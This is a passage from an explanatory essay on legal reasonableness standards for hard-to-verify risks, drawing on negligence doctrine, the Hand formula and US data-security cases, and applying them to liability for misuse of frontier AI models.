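# Reasonableness standards for risks that are hard to verify, and their use against AI misuse

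## What a reasonableness standard is, and why some risks are hard to verify

A reasonableness standard is a legal test of whether someone acted as a reasonable person or firm would have. Whoever judges the case, often a jury but sometimes a judge or a regulator, decides what was reasonable in the circumstances. Courts in England and the United States have used such standards for about two centuries to decide who pays for fires, shipwrecks and road accidents. Legislators use them too, usually when they can identify a danger but cannot list in advance the precautions it requires.

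With artificial intelligence, the problem takes a new form, which is how much an AI model may help with an attack before releasing it is unreasonable. The concern here is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give an example in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A company releases a powerful general-purpose model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Within months, someone uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing American law. Their example is an easy one, though, because it stipulates that the attacker could not have managed without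 the model and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack, both of which a court would have to determine.

One possible answer is to use a hypothetical person, as the law does. A model's capability would be acceptable if a reasonable attacker, using reasonable effort, could not use the model to breach a security-critical target such as a power grid or a water plant. Whether this could work depends on how well reasonableness standards work for dangers that nobody can measure.

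### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. As Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains, the injured person must prove each element of the claim to be more likely than not. Lawyers usually count four:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim care. Courts now read this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, though they are warier when a third person committed the harmful act.
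- **Breach.** The defendant took less than reasonable care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the link between the two was not too remote or unforeseeable.
- **Harm.** Somebody suffered an actual injury, normally to body or property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence.

The causation element matters a good deal for AI misuse. Researchers call how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with other available means "uplift". If the attacker would have done the same damage with a search engine and a textbook, the developer's carelessness was not a but-for cause of the damage.

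Courts use the reasonable person standard to decide breach, and the classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). The defendant had built a hay rick at the edge of his land, near the plaintiff's cottages. Over five weeks he was warned repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he had insurance and said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the rick, which may have made things worse. The hay ignited by itself and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that he was not liable if he had honestly followed his own best judgment, since he could not help lacking the highest order of intelligence, and that the standard of a prudent man's care was too uncertain to apply. Chief Justice Tindal replied that the defendant's alternative was even vaguer, because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to decide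 whether somebody had shown ordinary prudence.

Tindal could treat it as common knowledge that badly stacked hay ferments and burns, so the jury could judge from experience. Choi applies the same objective test to AI. Under it, an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, but neither would have to apply research that practitioners have not yet adopted.

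Common practice in a trade is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale and lost two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither master heard the evening forecast. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. The American federal judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. His task was easier because an adequate radio was cheap and the masters of four other tows had put in to shelter that same day, relying on the weather reports and a falling barometer. Hand remarked that courts do not often get evidence like that.

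Because competent doctors and lawyers disagree so much within their fields, the law is more lenient with them and holds them liable only for departing from an established custom of their profession. Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI better while methods are still changing. It would at least make developers testify about what their custom is, and courts could still punish practices that are plainly unacceptable. But a small group of competing firms would set the custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. If those rivals became less careful, a customary standard would fall too.

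### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful they were. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add new activities and typically will not hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground for a dangerous object that has left its control.

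Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Courts originally intended this liability to be strict, so that victims could recover without proving fault. Choi finds that courts have since moved back toward fault, and that reasonableness now governs most of product liability. The main remaining difference from ordinary negligence is that the court looks for a defect in the product instead of fault in the people who made it.

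The economic comparison between strict liability and negligence turns on what a court has to know. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out with three quantities: x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and x* is the spending that makes this sum smallest. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, and therefore chooses x*. Under negligence, if the court demands exactly x*, the injurer again spends x*, because spending less brings liability and spending more buys nothing. But a court that applies strict liability need only observe the harm. A court that applies negligence has to work out x*, and for that it needs p(x): how fast the probability falls as care rises.

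Negligence has a second gap in this model, because an injurer who has taken due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen and so has no reason to do less of the activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would struggle to include in the standard of care.

Choi argues that this seemingly good argument for strict liability wherever probabilities are unknown assumes that the injurer knows more than the court. If AI developers do not know how to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability deters them without revealing any useful knowledge. Choi concedes that critics who think AI is not ready for public release would not object to that result.

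### The Hand formula

Hand set out the best-known formula for negligence fifteen years after the tug case, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On 4 January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines on a tier of barges. The tier broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it below the waterline. Two tugs on the scene had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the attendant who looked after the barge, had left twenty-one hours before the tier broke loose.

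The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Hand went through a century of cases on absent bargees, found no general rule in them, and explained why there could be none. The owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

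B < P × L

A defendant must take a precaution when its cost is less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Hand did not assign numbers to these terms. He reasoned from the short January days and the busy wartime harbour, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose a company could spend 2 million dollars a year on a precaution that would remove the risk of a 10-billion-dollar loss. If the yearly probability of that loss is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1 million dollars a year, and the company need not take the precaution. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year, and the company must take it. The threshold is 1 in 5,000, where the expected loss equals the price of the precaution. Two honest experts could easily differ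 by a factor of ten in their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a court could not use an experiment to determine which of them was right.

Hand took a similar view of more ordinary accidents. In *Moisan v. Loftus*, the appeal of a passenger hurt when a truck skidded on a frozen patch of road in Vermont, Hand (1949) wrote that only one of the formula's three factors, the cost of care, can ever be put in numbers, and often not even that. He thought injuries vary too much to estimate, and that probability could in theory be calculated from statistics, "if any statistics were available, they never are". He called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", useful at most for directing attention to the factor that decides the case.

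How far courts use the formula is disputed. Richard Posner, first as a professor and later as a federal judge, argued that Hand had only made explicit what courts had long done implicitly. Yet even he, in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), described the formula as the most precise test analytically but "not necessarily" operationally. In that case, a hotel guest assaulted by an intruder sued the hotel and lost. Hannah Brenner Johnson (2020), in a rewritten dissent, objects that courts often undervalue the loss in cases of sexual violence, which suggests that L can be as unreliable as P.

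*Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (Wright 2003) is the fullest attack on the test. In five decades as a federal judge, Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and on Wright's reading never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Judges almost never include it in their instructions to juries. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times between 1947 and July 2002, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's court after he joined it. These counts are good evidence that judges do not calculate. Posner's claim, however, is about what judges weigh without saying so, and the counts are weaker evidence about that, although Wright also cites studies that find little implicit use of the test.

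Wright thinks courts instead apply ideas of justice, so it matters who puts whom at risk and for whose benefit. People generally consider it wrong to impose a substantial, foreseeable risk on others for private gain, even when the gain exceeds the expected loss. A company could then have a duty to take the 2-million-dollar precaution at odds of 1 in 10,000. But someone still has to decide whether a risk is substantial and foreseeable, which also requires judging probability, though without numbers.

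### Four reasons why a risk can be hard to verify

A risk is hard to verify when nobody can establish its probability, or rule it out, by testing before the harm occurs. The reasons vary from case to case, and so do the possible remedies.

Some risks are hard to verify because the events are rare. Suppose ten companies each ran the risk in the invented example for ten years without an accident. A clean record like that would occur about 99 per cent of the time if the yearly probability of an accident were 1 in 10,000, and about 90 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 1,000, so it hardly helps anyone choose between the two figures. To rule out 1 in 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the industry would need about 15,000 accident-free company-years. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, and AI developers replace their models far too often for that.

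Unlike storms, attackers adapt. A burglar or a hacker tends to look for the weakest point. The probability of a successful attack therefore depends on what the attacker knows about the defences, and it can change the day after a test. Replaying last year's attack methods against a system measures how well it resists those methods, but may not show how well it resists new ones.

Secrecy is the easiest of the difficulties to fix. Companies hold test results and incident logs that outsiders never see, governments classify what they know about hostile groups, and attackers conceal their plans from everyone. A legislature can order companies to disclose what they hold, but it can do little to make attackers reveal their plans.

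The last difficulty is proving that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. One success is enough to show that a model can help with an attack, but a hundred failures show only that particular testers did not get the help they were looking for with the prompts, tools and time they had. Someone more skilled or more patient might succeed next month. More testing makes the absence of the capability more believable but cannot prove it. It is also unclear what to measure. Choi cites the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. Choi concludes that the disagreement is more fundamental than how much risk people will tolerate.

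### Rules and standards

A lawmaker faced with such a risk can write a rule or a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precision as a separate matter. Both rules and standards can draw fine or coarse distinctions, although in everyday speech a rule is precise and a standard vague.

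*Carroll Towing* shows how a court can specify the required precaution only after the harm has occurred. The rule that a barge owner must keep a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight is as definite as a regulation, but the owner of the *Anna C* learned of it in January 1947, three years after the barge sank.

A rule typically costs more to create than a standard, because somebody has to investigate the problem in advance. A standard tends to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it requires and a court must then decide. In simplified form, if a rule costs R to write and saves s each time somebody has to apply the law, it pays for itself once the number of applications exceeds R/s. This favours rules for common conduct, such as driving, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the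 law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which is another advantage of rules.

### Lawsuits or regulation

Lawmakers must also decide whether to rely on lawsuits after harm occurs or on an agency that supervises conduct beforehand. This differs from Kaplow's choice between rules and standards, since an agency can enforce a vague standard and a court can apply a precise rule. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that bear on the choice between lawsuits and regulation.

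The first factor is whether the people who run a risky activity understand it better than the state does. If they do, liability lets them use what they know. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect frontier AI companies, which make the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to know considerably more than their regulators. That favours liability, but the companies may not know enough about a hard-to-verify risk either.

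The second factor is whether the injurer can pay, and liability works badly on this factor. Suppose the company in the invented example has assets of 1 billion dollars, and everyone agrees that the yearly probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. If the company skips the precaution, society loses an average of 10 million dollars a year. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 1 million dollars a year, and it saves money by skipping the 2 million dollar precaution. This would also be true under strict liability.

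Victims may also never sue. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. In principle, courts can correct for this by raising damages. Shavell shows that if injurers pay only a fraction q of the time, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. If a quarter of victims could trace the harm to its source, the $10 billion award would become $40 billion. But a company with $1 billion could not pay either amount in full, so the increase would not change its incentive.

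Administrative cost, the fourth factor, favours liability because courts act only after harm occurs, while an agency has to supervise all the time. But the saving is smaller than it sounds, since by some estimates that Shavell cites, the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim.

For catastrophic misuse, then, the factors conflict, and inability to pay matters most. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack knowledge about risk and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of frontier AI. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation, with lawsuits filling the gaps.

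### Why lawmakers turn to standards, and what they lose

An agency writing a rule against AI misuse has to specify which safeguards are enough. If it publishes a list, attackers can read it and work around it. The agency also knows less than the companies do and has no agreed measurement to use as a threshold. A standard of "reasonable care" avoids these problems by leaving the question of which safeguards are enough until later. By Kaplow's reasoning, the rarity of catastrophes strengthens the case for such a standard, because courts would seldom have to decide what it requires, though developers would have to do so at every release.

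Leaving the content of the standard for a court to decide later makes sense if the court will know more by then. After the gale of 1928, the court had the text of the forecast, the price of a radio and the testimony of captains who had taken shelter. After an AI-assisted catastrophe, the court would have one striking new fact, the catastrophe itself. That fact is evidence about the size of the risk, because a loss in a given year is ten times as likely if the yearly probability was 1 in 1,000 as if it was 1 in 10,000. But the legal question is what a reasonable company would have believed beforehand, so the court should ignore the catastrophe when answering it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes this hard.

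Courts also need a supply of cases to work out what a standard requires. Hand could draw on decisions about drifting vessels going back to 1843. But catastrophes produce few lawsuits, and most viable claims settle before judgment. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a final decision may take years or even decades. Until then, developers have to guess how much care the law requires. Shavell reports that this uncertainty can lead injurers to take too much care, for fear of a mistaken verdict. A company that could never pay the damages is more likely to take too little.

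With no probability to check and few precedents, a court will probably look to what other developers do. That can be a poor guide where a field has no settled view of good practice. Choi notes that after long efforts to define "reasonable" software development, the factions remain sharply divided, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. *The T.J. Hooper* gives judges the authority to find a whole industry careless, but Judge Hand could point to a cheap radio and compare the defendants with four cautious tug masters. If every AI developer has left out the same precaution, a judge may have no comparable evidence.

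## Data breaches and the duty of reasonable security

Courts have far more to compare in data security cases than they would after an AI catastrophe, because breaches are common and many companies hold the same kinds of records. But failed attempts to break into a computer system cannot prove it secure, just as failed attempts to elicit harmful behavior cannot prove an AI model harmless. American lawmakers have mostly required "reasonable" security for personal information and left companies to work out what that means. The *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), from the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal institute, reviewed such laws and found no component that even half of them explicitly required.

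### Wyndham and fair notice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, polices data security mainly under a general ban on "unfair" business practices. Congress deliberately left the word undefined in 1914, after a Senate committee concluded that businesses could invent new unfair practices even if the law listed twenty. Since 1994 the agency has had to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In 2005 the FTC began using this power against companies with weak cybersecurity, and nearly all of them settled.

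The hotel group Wyndham fought the FTC over three data breaches. In April 2008 hackers got into the network of a hotel in Phoenix, guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account, and took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts. They returned in March 2009 with malware from the first attack, which Wyndham had not looked for, and went unnoticed for two months. Late that year they broke in again. The FTC said the hackers took card details from over 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text, that one system used "micros" as both its username and its password, and that another had not had a security update in more than three years.

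In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The Third Circuit found no authority for this. A company can be liable for harm that a criminal inflicts if the crime was foreseeable, and Wyndham would have found it especially hard to argue that the second and third attacks on it were unforeseeable.

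Wyndham also invoked fair notice, the constitutional principle that people must be able to tell what the law forbids before the state punishes them for it. The company said it could not have known which security measures the FTC required, and claimed a right to know them with "ascertainable certainty".

Judge Ambro held that how much notice a company is owed depends on who interprets the statute. When a court defers to an agency's interpretation, companies are entitled to know with reasonable certainty what the agency requires, because it may choose any reasonable reading and may change it after an election. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC ruling deserved deference, so the judges would interpret the statute themselves. In that case, a civil law about economic activity gives too little notice only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all.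 The court found this statute clear enough because a company could see that it had to weigh the probability and size of the harm at its current level of security against the cost of improving it, a test close to the Hand formula. The company only had to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful, even if it could not tell exactly where the line was.

That was easy on the alleged facts. The FTC said Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, not just weak ones. The agency had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and its 2006 complaint against a payment processor, CardSystems, closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. But the judges agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's settlements were of little use for working out what the law specifically required. When they asked whether the agency had ever told the public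 to read its complaints for guidance, its lawyer could offer no example.

The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the allegations as true and left open whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable. The parties settled before any court decided that question. *Wyndham* is therefore good authority that a bare duty can bind a company with no firewall, but much weaker guidance for a company with a mediocre one.

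### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Around 2005, somebody installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had set LimeWire to share the whole "My Documents" folder, which from July 2007 to May 2008 held a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

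An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency had not proved that anyone had suffered, or was likely to suffer, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in 2016, holding that the disclosure was itself a privacy harm. They ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already closed.

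In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) set the FTC's order aside for the Eleventh Circuit. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was an unfair practice, but he objected to the remedy. A company that disobeys an FTC order faces penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation. A single failure lasting a year could cost about $15 million, so the order must make clear what the company has to do.

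Tjoflat imagined a hearing on whether LabMD had disobeyed the order. The FTC says the new program is unreasonable because it lacks some measure x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z, until the court is managing the company's data security.

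Juries in negligence trials often choose between disagreeing experts, so the imagined hearing does not prove that nobody can judge reasonableness. In those trials the claimant has to show only that carelessness was more likely than not, and the usual remedy is damages for past harm. Tjoflat's objection applies when a regulator orders a company to have reasonable security and attaches daily penalties for violations. He noted that the order might have been enforceable if the FTC had kept to its specific complaint and told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

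The ruling threatened other FTC orders too, because most of the agency's existing data security settlements contained similar language, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The agency responded by making its orders more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that newer orders also required safeguards such as encryption and yearly staff training, aimed at the failures alleged in each case.

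### The Sedona test

The Sedona Conference tried to give judges the yardstick that Tjoflat could not find in the order. Its test works on the difference between the security a company had and the security it could have had:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden of the security measures, P the probability of harm and H its size. The subscript 1 stands for the measures in place at the time, and 2 for the alternative. If the added burden is smaller than the risk removed, the company's security was unreasonable.

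Suppose a clinic protects patient records with passwords, which costs $50,000 a year. One-time login codes would raise the yearly burden to $170,000, including $40,000 for delays when a doctor needs a record quickly. They would also cut the yearly probability of a breach from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If a breach would do $6 million of harm, the codes add $120,000 to the burden but reduce the expected loss by $180,000, from $240,000 to $60,000, so the clinic should have used them. Now suppose a monitoring service would halve the remaining probability for another $100,000 a year. It would reduce the expected loss by only $30,000, so the clinic can reasonably do without it.

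The clinic's case depends on whether the codes reduce the yearly probability of a breach by more than two percentage points. An expert who estimated a drop from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent would put the benefit at $90,000, which would clear the clinic. Hand's complaint that the statistics are never available applies here too. The commentary answers a cynic's objection that judges will plug in whatever probability gives the answer they want by saying that security professionals already estimate likelihoods and have several published methods for doing so. That is true, but having a method for producing an estimate does not show that the estimate is right. The commentary also takes no position on what a judge should do when nobody has numbers.

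The test is still more careful than the formula it is based on, because it counts burdens and benefits to everyone affected, so delays for doctors count as much as the clinic's expenses. It also counts new dangers that a precaution creates. For example, encrypting traffic between two computers protects the data but can hide an attack passing between them. Being unable to afford adequate security is not in itself a defence, so a company may have to close unless the public would lose so much from its closure that the burden outweighs the risk. H includes only harm for which the local law gives a remedy. Courts disagree about whether distress or loss of privacy qualifies, so the test could give different results for identical clinics in two states.

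Departing from industry custom hurts a company's case more than following it helps. If a claimant shows that the company lacked a customary security measure, and that this increased the risk of a breach, the company must justify the omission. It can challenge the custom itself, show that its own risks were different or its own method was as good, or show that its choice was justified by the costs and benefits. A company that followed the custom can offer that as evidence of reasonable security, but this evidence carries less weight because the whole industry may have lagged, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

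### The bank that asked its security questions too often

In *Patco*, judges decided a case about reasonable security without putting a number on either side of the formula. Patco was a small construction company in Maine that paid its staff online through Ocean Bank. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six payments totaling $588,851 from the company's account in seven days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407.

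Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business payments that the states have adopted, normally makes the bank bear such a loss. The bank can shift it to the customer if they had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

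Ocean Bank had bought a good security system, which gave every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000 and required the customer to answer security questions when the score passed 750. It also required answers for any payment over a set amount, which the bank lowered in June 2008 from $100,000 to $1. From then on, Patco's staff had to answer the same questions every time they made a payment. That gave a keylogger, a hidden program that records what somebody types, many more chances to capture the answers. The risk score also made almost no difference after the change, because the bank treated suspicious payments exactly like ordinary ones.

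The scores were accurate. Patco usually paid wages on Fridays from the same office computers and had never sent more than $36,635 at once. Its payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The first theft, sent from an unknown device to people Patco had never paid, scored 790. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores, and Patco learned of the thefts only when notices about some rejected transfers arrived by post six days later.

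The trial judge found the procedure reasonable. In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, Chief Judge Lynch (2012) reversed for the First Circuit, stressing that the failures together, rather than any one of them, made the procedure unreasonable. The vendor behind the scoring system had warned in 2005 against relying on security questions that were asked frequently. At least two earlier frauds at Ocean Bank had involved thieves who gave the right answers. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same software had added manual reviews or some other check, and many banks in the region had moved to devices that generate one-time passwords. The bank also applied the $1 threshold to every customer, regardless of circumstances.

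Lynch could decide the case without a probability. The bank already had the information and the staff to act on it, so the missing precaution was plainly cheap, and other banks were taking it. The court found the bank's procedures unreasonable even though its login technology fully met the federal guidelines for online banking, as Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out. The judges left some matters open, including what obligations a customer has to a bank whose procedures are unreasonable. It was also uncertain whether a keylogger had caused the theft, because Patco's own virus scan had deleted the file that might have proved it.

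### Judging a precaution after the harm

The risk scores were also good evidence because the software produced them before anyone knew about the thefts. A jury usually has to reconstruct what a danger looked like beforehand while knowing how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much that knowledge matters. They loosely adapted a real case in which ice on the Buffalo River tore a ship loose, the ship set another adrift, and the two crashed into a bridge. They asked participants whether the city should pay for bridge tenders in winter as a precaution against flooding.

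*When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment with three groups of participants. The first considered the question in advance, as an administrative hearing. The second saw the same expert testimony presented as a trial, after a flood had done the damage. The third also saw the trial, but at the end a judge warned them how hard it is to assess the likelihood of something that has already happened.

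Of the people who did not know about the flood, 24 per cent thought the city should hire the tenders. Among those who did know, 56.9 per cent thought so, according to Temple Law School's article, and they also thought the flood had been more likely. The judge's warning to ignore hindsight made no significant difference. The participants watched a slide show, not a real trial, so the exact gap may not carry over to court, but the result shows that such a warning is a weak remedy. The Sedona drafters tell judges to assess security as it stood at the time of the breach, which is correct in principle but depends on the same kind of instruction.

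Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes as the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents must have been careless. Both biases work against a company that has lost its customers' data. But courts should not ignore outcomes altogether. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, and courts have no consistent approach to such evidence. It is uncontroversial to treat an earlier breach as part of what a company could foresee when judging what it should have done before the next one, which is why Wyndham's position was so much worse after the second attack.

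### Too much care and too little

A company that cannot predict how a court will judge it may spend too much or too little on care. Richard Craswell and John Calfee (1986) explained both outcomes in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Extra care prevents accidents and also lowers the chance that a court will find the company liable. That second benefit goes only to the company, and it can push spending too high. But a company that might escape liability expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes, which pushes spending down.

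In Shavell's notation, where x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm, let F(x) be the chance that a court will accept x as enough. The company's expected cost is

x + [1 − F(x)] p(x)h

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how widely courts' decisions vary. Suppose a breach would cost $10 million and a company can choose among three levels of security. With predictable courts, it would lose a lawsuit over a breach 95 per cent of the time at the lowest level, 50 per cent at the middle level and 5 per cent at the highest. With unpredictable courts, the figures are 55, 50 and 45 per cent.

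| Spending on security | Yearly chance of a breach | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, predictable courts | Company's expected cost, unpredictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | $600,000 | $575,000 | **$375,000** |
| $300,000 | 2% | **$500,000** | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $380,000 | 1.5% | $530,000 | **$387,500** | $447,500 |

Society does best if the company spends $300,000. When courts are fairly predictable, the company spends $380,000, because the last $80,000 makes it almost certain to avoid a lawsuit. When courts are unpredictable, it spends only $100,000, because extra care hardly improves its chances. If hindsight led juries to find negligence after every breach, the company would in effect face strict liability and would spend $300,000, provided it could pay the damages.

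In this example, a little uncertainty causes some waste, but a lot leaves customers exposed. This gives lawmakers a reason to make a vague standard more predictable, even if they cannot make it exact.

### Safe harbours and floors

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a safe harbour, in this case a defence against tort claims over data breaches, if they maintain and follow a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. These frameworks include catalogues of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Center for Internet Security's controls, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. The right scale for the program depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. The law is voluntary, so a company without such a program is not liable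 for that reason alone. In 2021, Utah passed a similar defence, and Connecticut began protecting qualifying companies from punitive damages only. Legislators have since proposed liability shields for AI firms.

Ohio's approach makes the standard more predictable by letting a company prepare its defence before a breach. A court may still have to decide whether the company's security program reasonably conformed to a framework, and a framework does not settle how much security is enough. The Sedona commentary notes that few frameworks explain how to decide what is reasonable for a particular organisation. It also criticises California's official guidance, which treated a list of twenty controls as the minimum, as cumbersome and static.

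Legal scholars disagree about how clear the duty already is. In *The Duty of Data Security*, William McGeveran (2019) compared public laws with private industry standards and concluded that together they define a clear duty for companies to assess their own risks and take precautions in proportion to them. Gus Hurwitz replied that this does not give companies the objective standard McGeveran wanted. McGeveran seems right about Wyndham, since its alleged passwords would have failed under any framework. But the two experts in Tjoflat's imagined hearing could both accept McGeveran's duty and still disagree about x. Tschider argues in *Locking Down Reasonable Cybersecurity Duty* that the duty should depend on situational risk. This helps a company organise its thinking, but experts could still disagree in the same way about borderline measures.

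Derek Bambauer (2021), in *Cybersecurity for Idiots*, suggests that regulators look for the worst failures first. His model is negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. Regulators would use existing security standards to set a floor and pursue the companies that fall below it. Companies would have clear notice of what is required, and the approach suits an agency with few staff because the agency would not have to work out the ideal level of security for any company. A floor would have caught a hotel system whose password was "micros", but probably not Ocean Bank, which had bought approved technology and then made it ineffective with a bad setting.

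### What official documents now ask for

An organization can also follow the wrong framework. Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the IT Checklist*, examined 292 American policy documents from 2000 to 2025 to see what "reasonable care" means for critical infrastructure, such as dams, railways and power systems. They sorted the requirements by type and by the stage of an attack they apply to. Excluding general mandates to manage risk, 139 of 218 requirements concerned anticipating attacks, mostly through administrative compliance and process.

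For systems that control physical equipment, 46 of 125 clauses were about withstanding an attack. Most of these referred operators to an outside technical standard. In 28 of them, the standard was a general information technology framework, which requires measures such as audit logs and complex passwords but no analysis of the physical hazard. Only 12 referred to engineering standards written for settings such as factories or ships. Eight clauses covered recovery, and seven of those were about notifying the government or coordinating a response. An operator could satisfy them all without showing that its equipment would return to a safe state.

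Ordinary security measures can even be dangerous in these settings. Locking an account after three wrong passwords protects data, but Jablonski and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which such lockouts kept operators out of building control systems during emergencies. The NIST catalogues they criticise are on Ohio's list. That is less of a problem for Ohio, because its law concerns personal data, and Jablonski and colleagues consider the catalogues excellent for that purpose. A legislature that copied the list for water plants would give legal protection to operators who took the wrong precautions.

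Claimed compliance can also differ from actual compliance. In a 2025 industry survey that the researchers cite, 69 per cent of defence contractors claimed to meet one of the NIST catalogues, but only 30 per cent passed a verified assessment. The researchers' own counts measure what documents require, not what operators do. They chose and coded the documents themselves, starting from a defence department chart, so military policy is overrepresented and the proportions may not hold for every sector.

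They want operators to trace each security measure to a physical hazard it prevents, and to build in fallbacks that work without computers, such as mechanical interlocks. They would also require an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system will reach a safe state even if an attacker gets in. They admit that this would cost more than a checklist and propose federal subsidies. Somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, but the operator would have to produce it before an attack, so that judgment would not be made in hindsight.

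## Anonymised data and the motivated intruder test

European data protection law already requires organisations to judge in advance what an adversary could do with reasonable effort. A hospital that wants to publish patient records can remove the names, but it cannot prove that nobody will trace a record back to a patient. The risk depends on what other information exists, who looks for it and what tools they have, all of which can change after publication.

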